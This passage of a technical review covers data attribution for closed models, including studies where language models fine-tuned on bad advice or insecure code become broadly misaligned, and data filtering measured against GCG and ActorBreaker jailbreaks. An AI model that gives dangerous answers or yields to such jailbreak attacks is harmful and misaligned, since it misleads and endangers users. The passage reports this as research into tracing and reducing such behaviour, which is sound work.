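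Some of the agreement between student and teacher isn't due to copying, since any two good classifiers agree on easy images. To check for this, Stanton and colleagues trained other students to imitate a different teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Starting a student from the teacher's initial weights made its internal features slightly more similar to the teacher's but didn't make its predictions more similar.

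Later work confirms that students copy their teachers imperfectly but do pick up something specific to them. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement between students and teachers always fell short of 100 per cent. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a study of classifiers for particle physics, distilled students repeated more of their teacher's mistakes than undistilled ones did, in all 30 teacher–student pairs. A proxy that repeats the target's mistakes would help an auditor explain one if its scores also traced the mistake to the right data.

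How closely a student language model matches its teacher depends heavily on the student's base model. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) compared the probabilities that students and teachers gave to the students' own text. The probabilities agreed closely when the teacher was a further-trained version of the student's base model, and much less when the two models came from different families. An outsider imitating a closed model normally has to use a student from a different family, because the closed model's base model is closed too.

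Copying the target's outputs more closely would therefore remove only one of two obstacles. Zhang and colleagues neither report how closely their proxies' outputs matched the target's nor compare the gradients, so their experiment can't show which obstacle mattered more.

### Other uses for the queries

The split between errors and gradients suggests a way to use query access with less work. TRAK needs each training example's probability of the correct class for its matrix $Q$. An outsider could get these probabilities by querying the target, once per example for a classifier, instead of training a proxy to imitate them. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and the gain may be small, because Khaddaj and colleagues found that $Q$ did more harm than good when networks were very confident.

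An outsider can also query the target without a proxy. *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* (2024) studies a method that places a training example in a language model's prompt as a demonstration and measures how much it helps with the test question. This is related to gradient methods because a demonstration can act like a small update to the model's attention weights. But the target has already trained on the example, so including it in the prompt may help very little, even if it was essential during training.

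## Scores from untrained and merely pretrained models

Every proxy described so far was trained on the target's data. Zhang and colleagues also tested attribution without that training. In their setting, a team knows the model's full configuration but has no copy trained on the data. It can compute gradients at random starting weights or, if it plans to fine-tune a public model, at that model's published weights. If either option works, an outsider with a closed target could also avoid training a proxy.

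### Why the theory does not cover this

The derivation of the influence function assumed that training had reached a minimum, where the average gradient $\nabla R$ is zero. At random weights it is far from zero. Without that assumption, the same quadratic approximation gives a different shift in the minimum per unit of extra weight on an example $z$:

$$-H^{-1}\nabla L(z) + H^{-1}H_z H^{-1}\nabla R.$$

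$H_z$ is the Hessian of the loss on $z$ alone. The first term is the usual formula. The second corrects for how the gradient on $z$ changes on the way to the minimum, and it vanishes only when $\nabla R$ is zero.

In the three-point model, leaving out the second term reverses a sign. With both weights at zero, the model predicts 0 for every input, so the errors are −1, −2 and −6 for *a*, *b* and *c*, and −4 for the test point.

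| Removed point | Influence estimate at zero weights | Influence estimate after training | Actual change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | +4 | +3 | +13.5 |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *c* | +24 | −3 | −4.5 |

Point *c* has a high label and raises predictions. This helps at the start, when the test prediction is too low, but does harm after training, when the prediction is too high. The LDS drops from 1 to −0.5. In this model, the correction makes the estimated shift exact. For *c*, the two terms are (6, 6) and (−5, −5), which sum to (1, 1), the same result the usual formula gives after training. The correction would not be exact for a neural network, because its loss is not quadratic.

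Classifiers are less prone to this mistake. The error on an example's correct class is the predicted probability minus one, which shrinks toward zero during training but stays negative, whereas the test point's error here changes sign.

Newer accounts of influence functions drop the assumption of a bowl-shaped loss. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that for neural networks the formula approximates a "proximal Bregman response function", which describes how the current model would respond to a reweighted example if a penalty kept it close to its present weights and outputs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) derives influence functions as a limit of differentiating through the steps of training. Neither result makes random weights a substitute for trained ones, because the response of a random network near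 its random weights is a different quantity from the response of the finished model.

Neural tangent kernel theory would also justify using the starting weights, but only under strict conditions. The kernel is the table of products between output gradients, which also appeared in the discussion of distillation. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the theory's requirements, including infinitely wide layers, infinitesimal learning rates and weights that barely move from their initial values. The kernel then stays constant throughout training and is the same for any random start, as *Training-Free Neural Active Learning with Initialization-Robustness Guarantees* (2023) explains. Some practical methods already rely on this theory, such as DAVINZ, which values whole datasets with an untrained network, according to *Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized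 Bayesian Inference* (2026). But the kernel changes during training in networks that learn features, so for them the starting kernel is only an approximation of unknown quality.

### Results on random weights

Zhang and colleagues tried four methods on randomly initialised models: TRAK, influence functions, TracIn and representer point selection, which explains a prediction through the features that reach the last layer. They used logistic regression and a three-layer network for handwritten digits, and ResNet-9 for cats and dogs. They measured the LDS with 5,000 training and 500 test examples. For the mislabelling test, they flipped 10 per cent of 1,000 labels.

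TRAK beat chance on both tests, with an LDS clearly above zero and an AUC above 0.5, and averaging over more random networks, up to 100, improved its results. Influence functions and TracIn also beat chance, but by less. Representer point selection was close to random, possibly because its formula holds only where training has converged with a penalty on the last layer's weights.

They also ran the removal test on a three-layer network trained on 500 images of digits or clothing, using 100 correctly classified test images. Deleting the training images selected by any of the four methods flipped more predictions than deleting random ones, even when the scores came from random weights.

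Splitting a gradient product into errors and a kernel suggests where these results come from. In an untrained two-class network, every probability is near 0.5, so the product of the two errors is about +0.25 when the labels match and −0.25 when they differ. The kernel then measures how similar the two inputs are after passing through random layers. A cat photograph therefore gets a high score for a test photograph of a similar cat, and a photograph of a similar-looking dog gets a negative score. These scores are often correct, but predicting them requires no knowledge of a trained model. Averaging over more random networks makes the similarity estimate more precise without adding information about what training does.

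*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a comparable effect in language models. A search for interpretable features scored between 0.60 and 0.68 on models with random weights and between 0.76 and 0.84 on trained ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarity between input embeddings that survives random projection.

Zhang and colleagues compared their scores with chance. Comparing them with a simple similarity measure, such as pixel distance combined with the labels, would show whether the random network adds anything.

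The flipped-label result is harder to explain. With a single checkpoint, TracIn's score for an example's influence on itself is the squared length of its gradient. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, point out that random weights contain no information about labels, so in theory this length shouldn't depend on the label. Flipping the label should then leave TracIn's score unchanged on average. TRAK might still detect flipped labels in ten-class data, because its correction matrix is built from gradients for the labelled class, and a 3 labelled as a 7 is unusual among the 7s. With two classes, flipping a label only reverses the sign of the gradient, which cancels in the self-score. Small successes could also be due to chance, since an AUC from 100 flipped labels among 1,000 has a standard error of about 0.03.

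Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, found that gradient lengths at random weights selected CIFAR-10 training data no better than random choice, contrary to an earlier report by Paul and colleagues that they could pick out a good subset. The gradient lengths mostly tracked the length of the input's vector of pixel values. The earlier result came from a software bug that loaded the latest checkpoint when the one at step 0 was requested, so the "untrained" scores came from trained networks. Scores from a little way into training did work.

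### A pretrained GPT-2

Pretrained weights give much better attribution scores than random ones. Zhang and colleagues computed TRAK scores for WikiText-2 with the published GPT-2 and with a GPT-2 fine-tuned on that text, and tested both sets of scores against fine-tuned and retrained copies. The published model's scores reached an LDS of 0.182, and the fine-tuned model's reached 0.161.

They then kept the 60 per cent of training passages with the highest scores and fine-tuned a fresh GPT-2 on them. Both selections gave a lower evaluation loss than a random 60 per cent, and the two were about equally good.

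The pretrained model's lead of 0.021 is too small to show that fine-tuning makes the scores worse, and it would shrink to 0.013 with the other LDS that the paper gives for fine-tuned GPT-2, 0.169. But the pretrained model seems to do at least as well as the fine-tuned one. This is notable because TRAK normally gains from averaging over separately trained copies, and only one GPT-2 of this size has been published, so repeated runs could vary little besides the random projection.

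The result also depends on a weak comparison. EK-FAC and SOURCE both scored higher on the same model and dataset in tests by Quirke and colleagues. Those methods may use information from the fine-tuned weights or the training run that TRAK misses. Nobody has shown that a pretrained checkpoint can match their scores.

### Does a score describe the model or the data?

A pretrained checkpoint gives the same scores whatever happens during fine-tuning. If these scores do as well as those from the fine-tuned model, TRAK on the fine-tuned model may mostly be measuring how similar the examples are, and only slightly what the target learned from them. That would be a serious problem for a customer who wants to know why one particular fine-tuned model gave a strange answer, but a minor one for a team choosing data, since similar text tends to help.

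Zhang and colleagues reply that gradients at an untrained or pretrained model already point in directions that reduce the loss, so these gradients can be used to identify influential examples before training begins. TracIn's derivation supports this for the first step, where the product of gradients equals, to first order, the example's actual contribution. Park and colleagues also found that TRAK can use models whose training stopped before convergence, which takes less compute.

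The usefulness of scores from an untrained or merely pretrained model depends on how much influence changes later in training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied a small linear network that learns the properties of animals and plants. While the network learns to separate animals from plants, the example "dog" helps it learn "sparrow". Later, when it learns to separate mammals from birds, "dog" makes it worse on "sparrow". They found the same pattern when they retrained the network without "dog" and tracked the loss over time. When they removed an example for only a short stretch of training, it did the most damage at the stage where their measure of the example's influence had peaked.

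Early gradients therefore capture coarse distinctions better than fine ones. This fits the GPT-2 result, because the model learned most of what it needs for Wikipedia text during pretraining, and three epochs on 4,656 passages are unlikely to take it through many new stages. By the same reasoning, scores from random weights should be less reliable, because the model still has every stage to go through.

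### Form and content

Several 2026 studies examine what gradient scores respond to in language models. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026; not the Kim who rescaled attention heads) separated the task from the answer format. They took five sets of questions, including general knowledge, school mathematics and predicting the output of code, and wrote each in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, and JSON, a structured data format, which gave 35 datasets. They computed gradients for 64 examples from each dataset and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of examples from two datasets, with a correction for noise.

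Datasets with different tasks but the same kind of format had a similarity of about 0.4, while datasets with the same task but different kinds of format had a similarity near zero. The pattern held across eight models from four families, and from the earliest pretraining checkpoints to the finished models. Shared answer words can't fully explain it, since Kim and colleagues left out the layers that convert between words and vectors.

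The effect also appears in data that other researchers have used. The LESS method selects fine-tuning examples whose gradients resemble those of a target task. In its published selections for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, letter answers were 3.7 times as common as in the pool the examples came from. In its selections for a set of reasoning problems, answers with written-out reasoning were 2.4 times as common as in the pool.

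These results suggest that high gradient similarity is not a reliable sign of shared subject matter. The scores could still be right about influence, because training on letter answers may improve a model's loss on other letter answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that data in the right format often raises test scores.

Their averages would also hide links between individual examples. Two versions of the same dataset form 4,096 pairs of examples, of which at most 64 contain the same question in both formats. If those 64 pairs had a cosine of 0.5 and all others had zero, the average before the noise correction would be 0.008. The study also used plain gradient similarity, whereas influence functions and TRAK correct for curvature. This correction reduces the weight of gradient directions that many examples share, and a common answer format may well produce such a direction.

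In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) included such corrections and used retraining to establish which sentences the model had learned from. They trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. They kept the test items that only the model trained on the full data got right, and checked whether attribution found the removed sentences.

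The grammar results varied widely. In the model trained on the most text, up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the right pattern for phrases like "there are few cars", but at most 30 per cent did for reflexives like "himself". Models trained on less text did clearly better on reflexives. Many sentences without the pattern were still related, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66 per cent of the top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Some of the sentences that mentioned only one may have helped the model learn the fact, because the researchers had also removed such sentences for less common names.

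Influence rankings also overlap with ordinary text search, though not closely. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, ranked 100,000 web documents for each of 100 prompts. With the one-billion-weight OLMo 2, EK-FAC shared 11 per cent of its top 100 documents with a standard word-matching formula, against 0.1 per cent expected by chance. Plain gradient products shared only 1 per cent with the formula. EK-FAC is the better estimator, so its closer agreement with text search suggests that the overlap is not just an artefact of crude methods. But Anders and colleagues did not retrain any models, so they can't show which ranking was closer to the true effects.

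### Scores from the output layer

One method makes the role of similarity explicit. In *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) take scores only from the layer that turns a language model's final internal state into probabilities for the next token. At each position $t$ in a text, the gradient for this layer is

$$r_t h_t^\top, \qquad r_t = p_t - y_t,$$

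where $h_t$ is the final internal state, $p_t$ the list of predicted probabilities, and $y_t$ a list with 1 for the true next token and 0 elsewhere. The product of two such gradients is the product of the errors times the product of the states:

$$(r_t\cdot r_s)\,(h_t\cdot h_s).$$

A forward pass is enough to compute both factors, so the method needs no gradients from the rest of the network. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of three tokens gives each a probability of 1/3. The error product is then 2/3 for two positions with the same true next token and −1/3 for two with different ones. For a model that has learned nothing, this factor therefore depends only on whether the next tokens match.

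To reduce this dependence on exact words, Ran and colleagues add a second score that treats tokens with similar output weights as similar. For the sentence "The cat is sleeping on the blanket", this score moved "Feline dozing on coverlet" from sixth place to fourth, above two advertisements that mentioned cats and blankets.

The tests compared pretrained models that had never seen the candidate data with the same models after fine-tuning on it. The tasks were to find examples containing a planted "Howdy!", to separate financial from medical text, and to separate good text from junk. On Pythia-6.9B, the average retrieval score was 0.912 out of 1, and the pretrained and fine-tuned models typically differed by only 0.024. The pretrained model can't have learned anything from the candidates, so success on these tasks shows that an attribution score recognises kinds of text, but not that it traces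 what a model learned.

Some gradient scores, however, do depend on whether the model has trained on the data. RapidIn, which compresses gradients from the whole network, scored 0.847 on the "Howdy!" task with one checkpoint and 0.103 with the other.

Recognising kinds of text can be enough for choosing data. Ran and colleagues used a pretrained model with 32 billion weights to select 5,000 texts from a pool of 50,000 that was 90 per cent junk. Of the selected texts, 87.6 per cent were good, compared with 63.8 per cent when word matching made the selection. A smaller model trained further on the selected texts became much better at predicting good text, but its accuracy on science questions barely changed, from 26.9 to 26.6 per cent.

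An outsider could closely approximate a closed model's error factor, $r_t$, if the interface returned probabilities for the 128 most likely tokens and the true one. Together these tokens account for 99.6 per cent of the squared size of $r_t$, but OpenAI's interface returns far fewer alternatives, if any. The other factor, $h_t$, is internal to the model, so the outsider would have to take it from an open model.

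## Scores borrowed from other language models

An outsider can get full gradients and internal states from an open model. Using one as a proxy is probably the most practical route for a customer who has fine-tuned a closed language model, because the customer already has the fine-tuning examples and can download an open-weight model for free. The customer fine-tunes the open model on the same examples, computes each example's attribution score on it, and uses the scores as estimates for the closed model.

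Training the proxy takes little compute with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small number of added ones. The gradients need entries only for the added weights. The proxy and the target share their fine-tuning data but usually differ in pretraining, so the scores are useful only if the same examples matter for both models.

### Bad advice and emergent misalignment

The fullest test of this approach is *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, by Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI. It concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful data also misbehaves on other subjects. For example, a model trained to give bad career advice may also give dangerous answers to medical questions.

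The researchers used three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education, and trained on 5,900 examples from each. They fine-tuned 11 models with between 1 and 14 billion weights: OLMo 3 7B, four sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Qwen 3 and three of Llama 3. They asked each model 44 questions, most of them unrelated to the training data, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and collected ten answers to each. A larger model, Qwen 3 32B, rated the answers from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned), and the researchers counted those rated below 3 as misaligned.

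Attribution here has to explain a general tendency instead of a single answer, so the test gradient combines all the answers. Let $s_{qk}$ be the rating of answer $a_{qk}$, the $k$-th answer to question $q$, and $\bar s_q$ the average rating for that question. In simplified form, the test gradient is

$$g = \sum_{q,k} (\bar s_q - s_{qk})\,\nabla\ell(a_{qk}).$$

Misaligned answers get positive weights and aligned answers get negative ones, so features that all the answers share, such as being in English, largely cancel. A training example's score is the cosine similarity between its gradient and $g$. For OLMo, Paulo and colleagues also used EK-FAC, which did slightly better, but they compared models using the cosine scores, which take less compute.

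They tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring 20 per cent of the examples (1,180 of them) and fine-tuning again. Each result is the average of 12 runs, which combine four random initialisations with three orderings of the data. The table gives approximate results for OLMo on career advice. WildGuard is an open model that classifies requests and answers as safe or harmful.

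| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | 45% |
| 20% with the highest influence | 40% |
| 20% with the lowest influence | 55% |
| 20% most harmful according to WildGuard | 45% |
| 20% least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

All the examples give bad advice, but some contribute much more to the general misbehaviour than others. When the researchers trained OLMo on one tenth of the data at a time, ranked by score, the top tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the bottom tenth about 20 points below. The rates for the tenths in between mostly followed the ranking.

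### How well the scores carry over

Rankings of which examples mattered were only moderately similar across models. On car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. On career and education advice, the correlations were weaker and sometimes negative. Several of the weak or negative correlations on education advice involved the smaller Llama models.

Two copies of the same model trained with different seeds had correlations of only 0.75 to 0.85. That is effectively the ceiling for these figures, because no borrowed model can be closer to the target than a second copy trained on the same data. If the random errors in different runs are independent and about equally large, dividing a correlation by 0.8, the midpoint of that range, removes their effect. This raises the range for car advice from 0.3–0.6 to about 0.4–0.75. Most of the disagreement therefore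 comes from differences between the models rather than noise between runs.

Paulo and colleagues next filtered one model's training data with another model's scores and retrained. They did this most fully for OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the top-scored examples usually still gave less misalignment than removing the bottom-scored ones, but the gap was generally smaller than with the target model's own scores. For Qwen 2.5 7B, for instance, the gap was about half as large with scores from Qwen 2.5 14B.

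Neither model size nor model series predicted which borrowed scores would work. The best scores for a Qwen or Llama model sometimes came from a different series. One model could also be a good proxy for a second without the second being a good proxy for the first. An outsider therefore can't choose a proxy just by finding the open model closest to the target in size or origin. Averaging the scores of several proxies might reduce the errors specific to each one, but the study did not test this.

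*From Reweighting to Rewriting* found that the versions of OLMo 2 with one and seven billion weights shared 41.5 per cent of their most influential examples and 49.5 per cent of their least influential ones, more than models from different series did. But the paper compared only four models, so this is weak evidence that the series matters. One model's ranking was also partly the reverse of the others', as between 12.5 and 15.2 per cent of the examples at the bottom of its ranking were at the top of another model's.

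### Why correlation and retraining can disagree

Filtering with a proxy's scores may work fairly well even when their correlation with the target's scores is only 0.4. Suppose the scores of both models follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $r$. The examples in the proxy's top fifth then average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean by the proxy's scores and $1.4r$ by the target's. If the target's scores are accurate and the examples' effects add up, filtering with the proxy's scores produces a fraction $r$ of the gap that filtering with the target's own scores produces. A correlation of 0.5 gives half the gap, which is easy to detect when the experimenter removes 1,180 examples at once and averages 12 runs.

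Under the same bell-curve assumption, two models with a rank correlation of 0.3 to 0.6 rank two random examples in the same order by importance about 60 to 71 per cent of the time, compared with 78 to 83 per cent for two seeds of one model.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026) argue in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* that such pairwise agreement is often what matters for choosing data. They compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned language models. For each pair of methods, they used the difference between two examples' scores under one method to train a logistic regression to predict which example the other method would rank higher. The regression has a single input and no intercept, so it can only learn whether to follow the first method's order or reverse it. Its accuracy therefore adds little information to Kendall's rank correlation,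 which counts agreeing and disagreeing pairs, though the accuracy is easier to interpret.

A more important difference is that correlation uses the target's own scores as the ground truth, although they are only estimates. As with the narrow image proxies, two sets of scores can agree poorly and still be equally accurate, and so filter the data equally well. Borrowed scores can even do better than the target's own if the proxy's gradients are cleaner. Paulo and colleagues put more weight on retraining because it measures the actual effect of removing examples.

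The choice of method can matter about as much as the choice of model. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) studied emergent misalignment with ordinary influence functions and with a variant that traces an internal direction representing a trait such as "evil". On three of the four datasets, the two methods' scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on the same model. The variant did better in the filtering tests.

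Correlation can also overstate a proxy's accuracy. Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, scored 10,000 examples for a Qwen model partway through fine-tuning, once with current gradients and once with training gradients saved 40 steps earlier. Early in training, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 but shared only 63 per cent of their top 1,000 examples. An auditor who reads only the top of a ranking should therefore not rely on a high correlation across the whole ranking.

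### Is a harmfulness classifier enough?

A borrowed score takes work to produce, so it should be more useful than a classifier that anyone can download, such as WildGuard, which needs no fine-tuning or gradients. WildGuard rated all the bad advice as harmful, but Paulo and colleagues could still rank the examples by the probabilities behind its ratings. On career advice for OLMo, the gap between removing the top fifth and removing the bottom fifth was about 2 percentage points with this ranking and about 15 with influence scores. Influence scores from the target itself also produced a larger gap than WildGuard for most of the other models.

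Borrowed scores have less of an advantage over the WildGuard classifier than the target model's own scores do. A proxy that recovered half of OLMo's gap on career advice would still do much better than WildGuard. But if a target's own scores produce only a small gap, borrowed scores might do no better than WildGuard.

The classifier did much better when the researchers mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard then separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Filtering with either method changed OLMo's misalignment rate by a similar amount, but EK-FAC was slightly more effective even though it was worse at identifying bad advice. A classifier is therefore the better first choice for a customer who suspects that a few harmful examples have slipped into an otherwise good dataset. Borrowed gradients are more useful when the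 examples all look equally harmful or harmless.

### Using the target's answers with another model's gradients

In the bad-advice study, each model's scores explained that model's own answers. A customer usually wants to explain the closed model's answers instead, and can compute the proxy's gradients on them, which requires only the answers' text. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code.

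They collected both models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Then they scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how closely their gradients matched those of the harmful answers. The table shows how well the scores separated the two types of code, grouped by the model that gave the answers. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model that gave the harmful answers | AUC with its own gradients | AUC with the other model's gradients |
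|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.604 | 0.832 |
| Mistral | 0.865 | 0.247 |

Mistral's gradients gave more accurate attributions for Qwen's answers than Qwen's own gradients did. For Mistral's answers, Qwen's gradients mostly ranked the secure code above the insecure code, with an AUC of 0.247, far below the chance level of 0.5. An outsider who had only Qwen's scores for Mistral's answers would blame the wrong examples and have no way to tell.

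The results also depended on fine-tuning the proxy. Before Mistral was trained on insecure code, its gradients gave an AUC of 0.502 for Qwen's answers, which is no better than guessing. Qwen's gradients before the same training gave an AUC of 0.535 for Mistral's answers. Reddy and colleagues tested only one pair of models. They checked only whether the scores separated two types of code, and did not retrain to see which examples caused the harmful answers.

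### Filtering data for several models at once

Reddy and colleagues had more consistent success with a broader problem, finding the ordinary, harmless-looking fine-tuning examples that can weaken a model's safety training. They worked with Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples, and took all their gradients from Qwen 3 0.6B, which they had not fine-tuned on the collection. To save computation, they used only the last four blocks of the network and compressed the gradients heavily. Computing gradients for the whole collection took about an hour on eight H100 chips.

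They removed the 20 per cent of examples whose gradients best matched those of known unsafe answers, then trained four larger models on the rest. They tested safety with GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, averaged over three training runs. The judge is a language model that rated how unsafe each example looked.

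| Target | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by the judge | 20% removed by Qwen 3 0.6B gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The borrowed gradients gave the lowest attack success rate for every target, including a model that came from another developer and had about 13 times as many weights. For Olmo, the 5-point advantage over the judge is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance. On ActorBreaker, a harder attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, the gradients again did best for all four models, lowering the success rate by 3 to 7 points compared with training on all the data. Most measures of ability changed little.

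The benefit depended on the share of data removed. For Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate of GCG fell steadily to 30.3 per cent as that share rose to 20 per cent, but it rose again to 39.0 per cent when 40 per cent was removed. The scores seem to have been useful for finding the most harmful examples but much less useful further down the ranking.

Reddy and colleagues suggest that these scores transferred better than those for insecure code because a general loss of safety is a more direct effect of the data. The link between insecure code and harmful answers on other subjects is less direct, so it may depend more on the model and its stage of training. They did not also filter the data with each target's own gradients, so the experiment shows that borrowed scores help but not how much less accurate they are than the target's own.

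### Earlier work on data selection

Researchers used other models' gradients to choose training data before they used them to explain misbehaviour. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used gradient similarity to select 5 per cent of a pool of about 270,000 instructions for each target task. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B on data chosen either with the model's own gradients or with those of Llama-2-7B. They tested the models on MMLU, on TydiQA, which asks questions in several languages, and on BBH, which tests reasoning.

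| Target | Test | Random selection | Llama-2-7B's gradients | Target's own gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 53.4 | 54.6 | 54.0 |
| | TydiQA | 53.0 | 57.5 | 54.6 |
| | BBH | 47.0 | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 60.0 | 60.6 | 61.8 |
| | TydiQA | 56.9 | 61.7 | 60.3 |
| | BBH | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 |

Selecting data with gradients borrowed from another model improved scores over random selection by 2.6 points on average, compared with 2.1 points for the target model's own gradients. Some of these scores varied by about 2 points between runs, so the difference is too small to show that borrowing is better. But there is no sign that borrowing reduced the benefit.

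Xia and colleagues reason that a selection will transfer if the products between examples' gradients are roughly equal in the two models. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because two models could disagree about many individual examples and still choose similar kinds of data. Kim and colleagues found that gradient similarity follows answer format in models from several developers, which is a likely reason for such agreement. In the data that LESS chose for TydiQA, short answers were 1.9 times as common as in the pool. The bad-advice examples have much the same format, so models would have to agree about finer differences between them, which may be one reason the models' rankings of these examples agreed less well.

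LESS also shows that fine-tuning the proxy can be important. Data selected with gradients from the pretrained Llama-2-7B gave that same model an average score of 46.2, hardly better than the 46.0 for random data. When the proxy was first fine-tuned briefly on 5 per cent of the pool, the average was 49.3. Part of the improvement may have come from other changes, because the fine-tuned version also combined four checkpoints and adjusted the gradients for the optimiser. With only one fine-tuned checkpoint, the average was 47.8.

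Training examples selected using one model can fail to help another. Su and colleagues used gradients from Qwen3-4B to select 1,000 examples from a mixture of school mathematics problems and general instructions. Qwen solved 66.1 per cent of test problems after training on the selected examples and 52.9 per cent after training on random ones. Mistral-7B solved 39.7 per cent with the same selection and 42.7 per cent with random examples. Su and colleagues point out that the selected examples had lengths that suited Qwen. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs on Qwen had a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the selection may not have harmed Mistral, but Mistral showed no sign of Qwen's 13-point gain.

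A proxy made from the target may avoid some of these differences. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* found that a compressed version of Qwen3-4B selected better data than a slightly larger ready-made Qwen model. However, only someone with the target's weights can make such a proxy.

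## Attribution through queries and fine-tuning, without gradients

Scores computed on an open model do not depend on how the closed model responds to the data. An outsider can observe that response by fine-tuning the closed model on different selections of examples, or by putting examples in its prompt. *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses fine-tuning to make many slightly different copies of the target model, and records each example's loss on every copy. A training example scores high for a test example if their losses tend to rise and fall together across the copies.

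### From covariance to influence

The full version of DAUNCE still needs gradients, but its derivation shows why such a score should measure influence. Let $\theta_0$ be the target's weights, $g_i$ the gradient of the loss $L_i$ on example $i$ at those weights, and $H$ the Hessian of the average loss. Each copy starts at $\theta_0$ and minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[L_i(\theta) - 2\xi_i\, g_i^\top(\theta-\theta_0)\Big],$$

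where each $\xi_i$ is a new random number between 0 and 1. Ordinary training on example $i$ pushes the weights along $-g_i$, and the added term pushes them back by $2\xi_i g_i$. The two cancel on average and leave a random push $\sigma_i g_i$, with $\sigma_i = 2\xi_i - 1$ between −1 and 1. The copy settles where the curvature balances all these pushes, at a distance from $\theta_0$ of about

$$\Delta \approx H^{-1}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma_i g_i.$$

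To first order, the loss on example $i$ then changes by $g_i\cdot\Delta$. The random pushes are independent, so if each has variance $v$, the covariance of two losses across the copies is

$$\text{Cov}(L_i, L_j) \approx \frac{v}{n}\, g_i^\top H^{-1} F H^{-1} g_j,$$

where $F$ is the average over the training examples of $g_i g_i^\top$. When the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, $F$ equals $H$. One $H^{-1}$ then cancels, which leaves the influence function multiplied by $v$. (Pan and colleagues take $v$ to be 1, although it is 1/3 for the random numbers they use. This rescales every score and leaves the ranking unchanged.)

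Kreer and colleagues reach a similar formula from Bayesian statistics. They replace the trained model with a probability distribution over plausible weights. To first order, removing a training example then changes the expected loss on another example by the covariance of their losses. The classical influence function is the leading term of this covariance, which is defined even when the Hessian has no inverse. This supports using covariance as a score, but they sample the weights by taking noisy training steps around the target, so their method requires full access.

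In the three-point model, for example, every training error is 1 or −1, so $F$ equals $H$. If each $\sigma$ is either +1 or −1, then $v$ is 1 and there are eight possible copies. The table shows four of them. The other four have all signs reversed and contribute the same products.

| Signs for *a*, *b*, *c* | Shift in weights | Change in loss on *a* | On *b* | On *c* | On the test point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
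| + + + | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| + + − | (2/3, 2/3) | 2/3 | 2/3 | −4/3 | 6 |
| + − + | (2/3, −4/3) | 2/3 | −4/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| + − − | (4/3, −2/3) | 4/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 | 6 |

The covariance is the average product of a training point's column and the test column. For *a* it is (0 + 4 + 0 + 8)/4 = 3, for *b* it is (0 + 4 + 0 − 4)/4 = 0, and for *c* it is (0 − 8 + 0 − 4)/4 = −3. The influence function gave the same three numbers.

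### The version for closed models

An outsider cannot compute $g_i$ for a closed model, so Pan and colleagues drop the random term. Each copy is then the target after further fine-tuning on a random subset of the data. To justify this, they measured the gradients during training and found that the random term contributed little compared with the ordinary loss.

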